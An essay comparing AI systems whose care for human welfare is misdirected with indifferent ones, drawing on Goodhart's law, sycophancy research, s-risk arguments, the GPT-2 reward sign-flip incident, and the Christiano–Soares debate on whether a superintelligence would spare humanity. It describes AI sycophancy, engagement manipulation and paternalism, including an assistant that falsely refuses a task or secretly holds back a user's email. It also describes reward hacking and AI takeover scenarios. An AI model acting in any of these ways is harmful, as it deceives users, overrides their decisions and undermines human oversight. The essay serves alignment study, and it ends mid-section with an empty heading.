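# When misdirected care for humans is worse than indifference toward them

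## What counts as misdirected care, and what counts as indifference?

An AI system can harm people through indifference or through misdirected care. An indifferent system's goals don't include human welfare, so any effect it has on people, good or bad, is a side effect. Care is misdirected when a system pursues something its makers chose to stand for people's welfare, and the stand-in is wrong. For example, a chatbot learns to flatter because flattery earns high ratings, or a safety filter withholds information an adult needs. Researchers discuss both failures in products now on sale and in hypothetical systems far more capable than people. It is not obvious which is worse, because a system that aims at people's welfare also acts on people, and any error in its aim affects them, even if a rough aim sounds better than none.

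"Care" here means what a system pursues and does not imply that it feels anything. Philosophers disagree about whether software could care for anyone. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) describes one camp that thinks friendship with an AI agent is impossible because software cannot care about you, and another that thinks a one-sided relationship can still involve genuine love. The comparison with indifference does not depend on which camp is right. OpenAI similarly uses "care" for behaviour that an observer could look for without a theory of machine minds. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and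 professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

### Proxies and how they fail

Nobody can measure welfare directly, so makers pick a proxy they can measure, such as a thumbs-up as a sign that someone was helped, and tune the system to raise it. This tends to break the link between the proxy and welfare, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

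David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished at least four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. In the regressional kind, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players with only some of the skill the coach wanted. In the extremal kind, strong optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers tend to be long, so a system rewarded for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, someone games the proxy.

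Whether misdirected care can be worse than indifference depends largely on whether a failed proxy does damage or simply stops helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats this question mathematically, using a goal G, a proxy M and the discrepancy ξ between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law holds. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, so that huge discrepancies are less rare, the law becomes strong. The correlation between M and G then turns negative among the highest values of M, so raising the score further tends to make the outcome worse. For a chatbot, ξ is the approval a reply wins without helping, and the worry is that a few kinds of reply win a great deal of approval that way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the dependence between G and ξ can also be very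 important, in addition to the shape of the tail.

This problem arises in chatbots through their training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method. A developer trains a large language model on a vast body of text, then collects people's judgments of its replies. The developer fits a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgments, and uses its predictions as the reward while adjusting the first model. Developers now add other material, including synthetic examples generated from documents like the Model Spec, but human feedback remains central. Most of the data captures short-term preferences, so the reward can rise while a person's longer-term interests suffer.

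### The forms it takes in deployed systems

Sycophancy is the form of misdirected care that pursues approval. A sycophantic system agrees with users or affirms them more than the facts or their interests warrant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 essay by Cotra, who described sycophants as people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy." *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not clearly separated sycophancy from personalization.

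*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for sycophancy with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift weakens what the paper calls epistemic integrity, meaning grounding in evidence and a readiness to correct. Warmth alone does not count, and neither does genuine agreement. A reply can meet all three conditions without containing a false sentence, for instance by building on a premise it should have questioned.

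A system optimized for engagement chooses content or replies to increase clicks, time spent or return visits, sometimes on the theory that people come back to what does them good. People do sometimes return for that reason. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, observe that a trusted friend is engaging too, but that we return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel a compulsion. A count of return visits can't distinguish between these reasons. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that the online environment and current business practices make failures of this sort worse.

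A paternalistic system follows a judgment, its own or its maker's, about what is good for a person, and needs no metric to do so. Gerald Dworkin gives the standard conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, without Y's consent, and only because X believes that this will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to have, so a chatbot can be paternalistic without any power to coerce. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that suits chatbots even better, because it covers any interference with a person's decision-making.

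Dworkin also separates weak paternalists, who override only a person's choice of means, from strong ones, who override ends. A weak paternalist will make a driver wear a seatbelt if she prefers safety to convenience, but only a strong paternalist will make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if she prefers the wind in her hair to safety. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes imposed goals from guidance that users have authorised, so an assistant that nags someone about her savings because she asked it to is not being paternalistic.

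Paternalism is harder to classify than flattery, because a paternalist may be right about someone's health or money. Whether the care is then misdirected depends on what welfare includes. If deciding for oneself is part of a good life, as Mill thought, then overriding a person's decision makes her life worse in one respect, even if the decision was bad.

### Why the classification is disputed

Two companies can run identical feeds that rank videos by watch time. The first chose this metric because its engineers believe that people watch what they value, and the second because it sells advertising by the minute. Does the first company's feed count as misdirected care and the second's as indifference, even though any harm to viewers is the same?

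Flattery raises the same difficulty. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant acts from a motive and a language model has none. They prefer "complacent", meaning that the model fails to challenge users because its training favoured agreement. Well-meaning developers can produce such a model by accident, and others can exploit the same tendency to keep customers. Human sycophancy does not look much like care either. *AI Deception* (2023) describes human sycophants as seeking favour and influence, often at the expense of the flattered person's long-term goals. A flattering model might therefore be indifferent to the person it flatters.

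Caution can also be mistaken for care, as when a chatbot sends every sad user to a therapist. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to do this even when it does not help the person could generalise toward "covering myself", which is closer to indifference than to paternalism.

One could extend the objection to all trained systems. Laukkonen and colleagues note that training on preferences is, as a mechanism, indifferent to any particular system of values, and a reward is only a number. On that view, all trained systems are indifferent, so there is no misdirected care to compare with indifference.

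The distinction holds if it depends on the makers' purpose. As a working rule, a system counts as misdirected care if its makers meant the measured quantity to reflect benefit to users, or said that they did. A watch-time feed whose owner wants advertising revenue and has never claimed anything else is indifferent. The same feed counts as misdirected care if the owner tells the public that time spent shows people getting value. The main general-purpose chatbots fall on the care side. In its document, Anthropic asks for attention to users' long-term flourishing and warns against sycophancy, excessive engagement and paternalism. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's Spec directs its models not to tell people what they want to hear. The company concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

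The drawback of this rule is that companies have commercial reasons to present a revenue metric as a measure of benefit, and the words "or said that they did" mean that such a claim counts even if it is insincere. Judging by private motives seems worse, though, since outsiders can rarely verify them and users rely on the public claim. The problem mostly goes away in thought experiments about much more powerful systems, because the writer stipulates what the system pursues.

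### A quarrel, and what to compare it with

Suppose a woman tells an assistant late one evening that she is going to cut off her sister after a quarrel.

A sycophantic assistant, with only her side of one argument to go on, replies that she is right to protect herself and that her sister sounds toxic, and offers a draft of the final message.

An engagement-driven assistant takes no position on the quarrel. It asks what else the sister has done over the years and suggests going through the old messages together tomorrow. Settling the quarrel would end the conversation, so replies that leave it unsettled score best.

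A paternalistic assistant works toward reconciliation whatever she has decided. It falsely says that it can't write such messages or, if it has access to her email, holds the message back until morning without telling her. OpenAI's Model Spec discusses a similar case, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. OpenAI recommends raising the possibility of regret and leaving the decision with the user.

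A phone company's support bot tuned to close tickets quickly is an example of an indifferent system. It sends her the steps for blocking a number and closes the ticket. Its goal makes no reference to her or her sister.

With no system at all, she rings a friend, or writes the message herself, or goes to bed.

Whether the sycophantic assistant harmed her depends on the baseline it is compared with. The first baseline is no system. The second is a neutral system, which does the same job without leaning toward approval, use or its own view of her good. It would point out that it has heard only one side, mention a few things she might weigh, and help with the message if she still wants to send it. The third is a system that pursues an unrelated goal, like the support bot.

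The verdict depends on the baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the outcome is the chance that she ends up with a break she later regrets, and that this chance is 30% with the sycophantic assistant, 15% with the neutral assistant and 35% with the support bot. With no system it is 40%, because alone, at midnight and furious, she would write something much crueller than the sycophantic assistant's draft. The sycophantic assistant is then better than no system and better than the support bot, but its risk is twice that of the neutral assistant. If she has a sensible friend who picks up the phone, her chance of a regretted break with no system falls to 10%, and the sycophantic assistant becomes worse than no system, though its reply is the same. Replacing the support bot with a calendar app that only records her next appointment makes the unrelated-goal baseline roughly the same as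 having no system.

It also matters what the sister has done. If she has been stealing from the woman for years, the break may be the right decision. In that case, the flattering reply supports the right decision by luck, and the paternalistic assistant harms the woman.

A comparison with a neutral assistant therefore cannot show whether people would be better off with no assistant, and neither comparison can show how a flatterer ranks against a system built for some other purpose. The ranking may also change as systems become more powerful. A chatbot can help to wreck a family relationship, but some writers fear that a far more capable system could be a near miss, with goals close to human values but wrong in a way that makes the outcome very bad. The worst outcomes they consider are s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

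### Recoverability

How bad a failure is also depends on whether people can recover from it. To recover, they have to notice the failure, stop it, and repair the damage for those it harmed.

To notice the harm, somebody has to recognise it as harm, and a woman who liked the reply she got may see nothing to report. To stop it, whoever runs the system must be able to change it or switch it off, which depends partly on the system's corrigibility, meaning its readiness to let people do so. Askell and colleagues appeal to both requirements when they explain why Anthropic puts human oversight first. They argue that because training is imperfect, a model may have harmful values or mistaken views, which people need to find and correct before they spread.

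Stopping a harmful system does not repair the harm it has already done. If a company withdrew the sycophantic assistant the next morning, the message to the sister would still have gone out. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living in it can no longer stop or repair, even if they understand what went wrong.

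## Can getting human welfare slightly wrong be worse than ignoring it?

A very powerful AI that placed no value on people might kill all of them while using the Earth for something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns whatever matter it can reach into paperclips. Some writers argue that an AI with nearly the right values could do worse, because it would have a reason to keep people, or minds like theirs, in existence and might give them terrible lives. They are comparing it with an AI that pursues an unrelated goal, and they assume both are powerful enough to determine what the future contains. Whether a little kindness would lead such an AI to spare people is a separate dispute.

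### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that getting human welfare slightly wrong can be worse than ignoring it. Most possible goals have nothing to do with what people care about. As developers steer an AI away from goals like making paperclips and toward human values, they also raise the chance that its values end up almost right. Such an AI might create huge numbers of the kind of creatures people sympathise with, some of which might suffer.

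In his first example, SignFlip, humans give an AI a perfect representation of their values, a function V that scores every possible future, and tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray then strikes the computer and reverses the sign, so the AI maximizes −V, which means minimizing V. It works toward the worst possible future by human values, in every galaxy it can reach. The more precisely the humans specified V, the worse the result. If campaigners had persuaded everyone to care about insects, for instance, the AI would torment insects too.

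Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory deals with errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for human sign errors. But people do make such errors. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer looked at a suspicious email that asked the campaign chairman, John Podesta, to change his password. The staffer later said he had meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Attackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

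In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI pursues that goal rather than its reverse, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds slightly abnormal brains that live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip, because the AI produces suffering only by mistake.

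The two examples call for opposite precautions. Giving the AI values that count only happiness would be safest against SignFlip, since reversing them would merely remove happiness. Values that count only suffering would be safest against MisconfiguredMinds, because nobody with those values would ask for a universe full of new minds.

### Fates worse than extinction

The argument works only if some futures are worse than a future with nobody in it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defends this by starting with individual lives. It cites a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated some conditions as worse than death, such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed. Many of the patients had not experienced the conditions they were judging, but some people in such conditions do choose euthanasia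 where it is legal.

Sotala and Gloor score a civilization by adding up its lives, counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, and by this measure it would have been better if nobody had existed.

The term "flawed realization" describes an AI that gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. This could happen, for example, if the AI learned from the wrong part of human history. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these could faithfully follow what people once believed and still allow a great deal of suffering.

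Other arguments about slightly wrong goals reach a weaker conclusion. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, examines Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", so that losing one component, such as boredom, could make the future worthless. Carlsmith finds the best formal support for this claim in the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which strong optimization breaks the correlation between proxy and goal. A powerful optimizer would then pick a future no better, by human standards, than a random arrangement of matter. Such a future would contain almost nothing that anyone would value, but also little suffering, so by this argument the slightly wrong AI is about as bad as the paperclip maximizer.

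A mathematical example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also shows a small error ruining the result without making it hellish. An agent can stay at a means to its goal or move on to the goal itself, which gives a large reward M but is followed by a long wait. If the designers' reward function mistakenly gives a twentieth of M for each step spent at the means, staying there yields more reward over time than occasionally reaching the goal, so the agent never reaches it.

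A near miss is therefore worse than indifference only if the faulty goal still leads the AI to create or keep minds, and those minds fare badly. An indifferent AI might also create minds that fare badly. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to guide their behaviour. It could also run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, and then delete them. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out, futures in which humans go extinct could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. The paperclip maximizer's future would contain no suffering only if making paperclips never required anything that can suffer.

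### Could work on alignment raise the risk?

Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, makes progress. He compares it to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue peaks at a tax rate somewhere between 0% and 100%. If nobody does any alignment research, the risk is about zero because the AI's goals have no connection to human values. If the research succeeds perfectly, the risk is zero again. Additional research therefore raises the risk before the peak and lowers it afterward.

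He adds a rough calculation for people who want to reduce suffering. Suppose that by default the future will contain one millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI with the goal of reducing suffering can remove at most that millionth, but if the goal's sign flips, the AI creates as much suffering as it can. The expected harm is about the probability of a flip times the maximum, and the expected benefit is at most a millionth of the maximum, so the goal does more harm than good in expectation if the probability of a flip exceeds about one in a million. By contrast, someone who wanted more paperclips would have little to fear from a flip, because the future will contain few paperclips by default.

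The one-in-a-million figure is a placeholder, and the result depends on it. If the default future contained a hundredth of the possible suffering, the chance of a flip would have to exceed 1% for concern about suffering to be worse than indifference. The calculation also ignores any happiness the AI would create. Tomasik draws no overall conclusion from it. He suspects that concern for suffering is good among people able to study these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

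He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than the alternatives, since his curve leaves out every other source of suffering. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate people in unbearable pain if that helped it. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create fewer sentient beings than one with the right values. But SignFlip and more realistic cases like it might be so bad that they dominate the comparison even if very unlikely.

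Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, compared building an AI to throwing a dart. He made the comparison in a 2021 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and it scores many points. Some other areas of the board have very negative scores, because an AI that wants something vaguely like what its programmers intended could produce astronomical suffering. A paperclip maximizer misses the board and scores zero.

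If most AIs were going to be indifferent to humans, slightly better alignment could make things worse by producing some that care about humans in the wrong way. Byrnes thinks most AIs will at least vaguely resemble what their developers intended anyway, because all developers want this, including those who never think about long-term risks, and the obvious techniques are good enough to achieve it. Better alignment would then mostly bring AIs closer to what their developers intended. The person who started the discussion was not convinced, arguing that an AI closer to human values might take more interest in creating sentient beings, so the number that could suffer might keep growing as alignment improved.

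Companies build today's chatbots with human ratings and written statements of values, which fits Byrnes's claim that developers will at least hit the board. It is much harder to establish how large the negative areas are and how close they lie to the bullseye.

### Keeping the worst outcomes out of the design

Developers who worry about near misses could also change what they build. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes staying far away from any AI design that would produce a hyperexistential risk, which he defines as an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains a complete description of human values, V, breaks this rule because it differs by only a single sign from an AI that maximizes −V. If the AI is vulnerable to extortion, V also determines which threat against it would be most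 effective.

He considers and rejects a patch in which the designers add a term W that ranks something harmless as the worst possible event, such as a sheet of paper bearing a particular string of characters. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But a capable AI could work out that the sheets were only a danger because W appeared in its goal. It would then do better, by its own standards, to leave W out of any successor it built, which would remove the protection.

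Yudkowsky prefers a more limited AI that carries out specific tasks, avoids large effects its operators have not approved, and never represents human values in full. If people trained it with labelled examples, they could put the same "bad" label on death and everything worse than death. Reversing the AI's goal might still get everyone killed, but the AI would lack the information to find anything worse.

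He accepts that the same approach can't work for ordinary extinction, since anything powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from destroying it. But he argues that outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers can stay far away from them.

The separation has a drawback. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that an AI unable to tell death from something worse would not choose correctly between them, and might refuse a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because learning that someone values freedom from pain requires comparing that state with being in pain. This objection is stronger for language models, because they learn from text that describes at length what people dread most.

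### The sign error in GPT-2

OpenAI researchers made a sign error of this kind, on a small scale, in 2019 while training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on people's judgments of its output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes one task in which the model had to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, and a preference model trained on their choices supplied the reward, r. A second term, the KL penalty, discouraged the model from drifting too far from the original GPT-2, which kept its output readable.

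With both terms in place, the ideal trained model produces a continuation y of an excerpt x with probability proportional to ρ(y|x)·e^(r/β), where ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gave y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best continuations are both plausible English and highly rated.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was optimised for negative sentiment and still wrote natural English. In effect, −r had replaced r in the formula, while ρ still kept the text fluent.

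The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it started from an innocent excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output."

The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it finished. They don't describe how they fixed it, but they suggest a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler halt the training.

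The incident shows that a sign error can slip into training and that a competent system can then produce output worse than noise. A rule meant to keep offensive text out of the training instead led the model to produce it. But the error was easy to catch, because anyone who read the output could see that something was wrong. The model could only write text, and the researchers lost one night's training.

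The same project had a milder failure when it trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Labelers wanted to work quickly, and copied sentences are easy to check. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the labelers' preferences did not always match the company's own. The model trained on the most ratings copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Its summaries were dull, but the researchers judged 29 out of 30 of its news summaries accurate, against 6 out of 30 for the model without this training. In this case, training on a somewhat wrong version of what people wanted was better than not training on it at all.

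### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

A goal can also fail because it omits something, even if every sign is correct. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot a goal that includes only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to better meet that goal.

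By their first theorem, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it is one. Under two conditions, the human's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

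- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is compact.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is easier to satisfy if each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is. The conclusion then holds for every choice of J attributes and every method the robot might use.

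For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only the first two in the system's goal because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes this goal, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the goal includes any other pair of these attributes.

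The paper also proves that two changes can help. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on its goal is a real gain. Alternatively, the human can revise the goal at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most then. The guarantee in that case requires that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among proposals to limit how hard an AI optimizes.

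The theorems compare the robot's result with the state of the world before it started, so they don't show that the robot is worse than an indifferent one. The model implies the reverse. Suppose an indifferent robot has a goal that includes none of the L attributes and needs the same resources for something else. It drives every attribute to its minimum, which is the worst state the model allows. A robot that cares about one attribute cannot do worse than that, and will normally do better. Misdirected care can be worse than indifference only if it makes possible outcomes that indifference would not reach.

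### An example with three goods

Suppose people's welfare depends on health, freedom and friendship, and 9 units of resources can be divided among them. Welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each additional unit spent on a good adds less than the one before. An even split gives 3 × √3, or about 5.2. A system that cares only about health puts all 9 units into it, which gives 3. An indifferent system takes all the resources for itself, everyone dies, and welfare is 0. Caring about only one of the goods is much worse than caring about all three, but better than indifference.

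Now suppose that freedom and friendship can fall below zero, as they might for someone locked in a ward for life to protect her health, and that each unit below zero subtracts one unit of welfare. The system can push each down to −4 and use the 8 units it gains to raise health to 17. Its own measure rises from √9 to √17, but total welfare is √17 − 8, or about −3.9, which is worse than if everyone had died.

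A smaller reduction would not have had this effect. If the system lowers freedom and friendship to −x each, the total is √(9 + 2x) − 2x, which is about 1.3 at x = 1 and reaches zero when x is about 1.8.

| What the system does | Health, freedom, friendship | Total welfare | Negative amounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about all three goods | 3, 3, 3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Cares about health, cannot push the others below zero | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
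| Cares about health, pushes the others slightly below zero | 11, −1, −1 | 1.3 | −2 |
| Cares about health, pushes the others far below zero | 17, −4, −4 | −3.9 | −8 |
| Indifferent, everyone dies | none | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent, keeps people alive as tools | −4, −4, −4 | −12 | −12 |

In this example, misdirected care is worse than indifference only if the system keeps people in existence, their welfare can fall below zero, and the system gains by pushing it there. If any of these conditions fails, the total stays at zero or above. SignFlip meets all three by construction. MisconfiguredMinds shows that the third condition can be weaker, since its AI gains from creating minds that happen to suffer, not from the suffering itself.

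An indifferent system can satisfy the same conditions, as the last row of the table shows. If it needs people, or programs that can suffer, and has a use for their distress, the outcome for them is worse than under the system that at least protects their health. Care mainly changes the first condition, because a system whose goal refers to people has a reason to keep them around, while an indifferent one will do so only if they are useful.

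The comparison also assumes that extinction is worth zero. Someone who thinks that killing people wrongs them, whatever their lives would have been like, might instead score extinction at −5, which would make the outcome of −3.9 better. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would use the last column of the table and prefer extinction even to (11, −1, −1), where total welfare is positive.

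A classical utilitarian, who adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, cares how long the bad outcome lasts. Sotala and Gloor note that a classical utilitarian might accept a period of mostly suffering if enough happiness followed it, but would reject a future whose total over all lives ever lived was negative. If people spent one generation at −3.9 and the next at 5.2, the total would be about 1.3, and survival would be better than extinction. If the system had locked them into the bad outcome permanently, each further generation would subtract another 3.9.

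## Would a superintelligence that cared about us a little treat us better than one that did not?

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might kill people for their atoms if it were indifferent to them. If it cared about them even slightly, it might leave them alone, since doing so would take so little of its resources. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated in 2023 whether this hope is reasonable. They compared slight care with complete indifference, which both assumed would probably end in human extinction.

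### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that living things can be burned for energy. He roughly recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. An AI could use that energy to launch its probes sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range.

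In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates how much energy an AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Suppose the AI builds a shell around the Sun to capture all its output. The Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion metres, so it receives πr²/(4πd²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The AI would give up that share of the Sun's output by leaving a hole in the shell. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which he doesn't give to everyone who would like it.

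Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to save people either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both will continue to exist. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue. An AI could probably gain more by using $77 of sunlight itself than by trading it to people.

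All this is a response to the claim that a superintelligence will leave people alone because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky's own figures suggest that an AI that wanted people to live could let them while giving up very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, and a trillionth of the Sun's output would cover that more than 400 times over. The hole in the shell would take about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, but that would be only a trillionth of the AI's supply if it controlled a few hundred more stars like the Sun. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI would care about people at all, and what it would do if it cared only very slightly.

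### Christiano's case against zero

Soares argued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that respect for other minds is a human value, which an AI won't pick up just by being intelligent. In one of his parables, humans ask the drones of an alien ant queen whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". Christiano, commenting on the post, did not dispute this, but he objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

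Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak creatures want for themselves, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on those wants. People kill cows when they gain something by it, but not for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found their confidence hard to justify because, by his estimate, the only intelligent species anyone has observed is at least a million times kinder than that.

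He then responded to the reasons for expecting zero kindness. If human kindness is only a misfiring of instincts toward kin and babies, selecting AI systems for doing what people like could misfire in a similar way. Yudkowsky had listed around ten accidents that made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano answered that if that many separate accidents each contributed some kindness, other minds would have had accidents of their own, which makes kindness look less exceptional. He also argued that training would do little to remove kindness, because a concern that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources hardly affects its performance.

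One argument did impress Christiano. It is that evolution shaped people while they were not very bright, and might have made them less kind if it had kept optimizing them as they got smarter. Developers do keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. He thinks this would eliminate kindness only if kindness were often a disadvantage in training.

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. People could die in the fighting, or because several AIs failed to agree on protecting them. An impatient AI might also be unwilling to spare them. Another participant estimated that sparing the Earth would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, which Christiano thought roughly right. That delay would matter little to a patient AI, but one that heavily discounted the future might not accept it if concern for humans made up only a trillionth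 of its values.

### Soares's reply

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI would satisfy them in that way.

An AI might satisfy people by granting their wishes, and perhaps only the most careful and conscientious people would still be alive and well afterward. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, but a baby has no settled view on whether it should be allowed to grow up. Soares would want the AI to act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, which Yudkowsky calls their coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence could work this out, but Soares sees no reason why it would choose to follow it over people's stated wishes, their momentary urges or the preferences implied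 by their behaviour.

He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would also teach it about friendship rather than give it what it wanted. An AI that cared slightly about humans might likewise find something close to what they want that it likes better.

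Christiano replied that when people find that their help is unwelcome, they normally try something else. Some utilitarians might press on with help that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but he thought most people would ask first. Soares had in mind a slower process, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences agree to every step and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He noted that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

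The online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky’s later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page called *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that lists ways slight care could go wrong. The page describes a hypothetical AI that has picked up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want".

| What the AI does for people | What happens to them |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget | Humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it |
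| Separates people for safety, then grants their wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfies every apparent preference, including spite | They live in a small world full of pain and cruelty |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | They outgrow those values but can't escape them |
| Lets people change, but steers the change | They become what the AI prefers |
| Counts almost all life forms equally as people | Nematodes get a paradise |
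| Digitises brains and leaves them in a simulation | Whoever masters the simulation first rules permanently |

The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Humans who love nature might still remove the larvae that eat their hosts alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about us. Yudkowsky and Soares say the cases in the table are examples rather than predictions. They expect that an AI would never begin to care in any of these ways, or would care in some much weirder way.

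### How far the arguments reach

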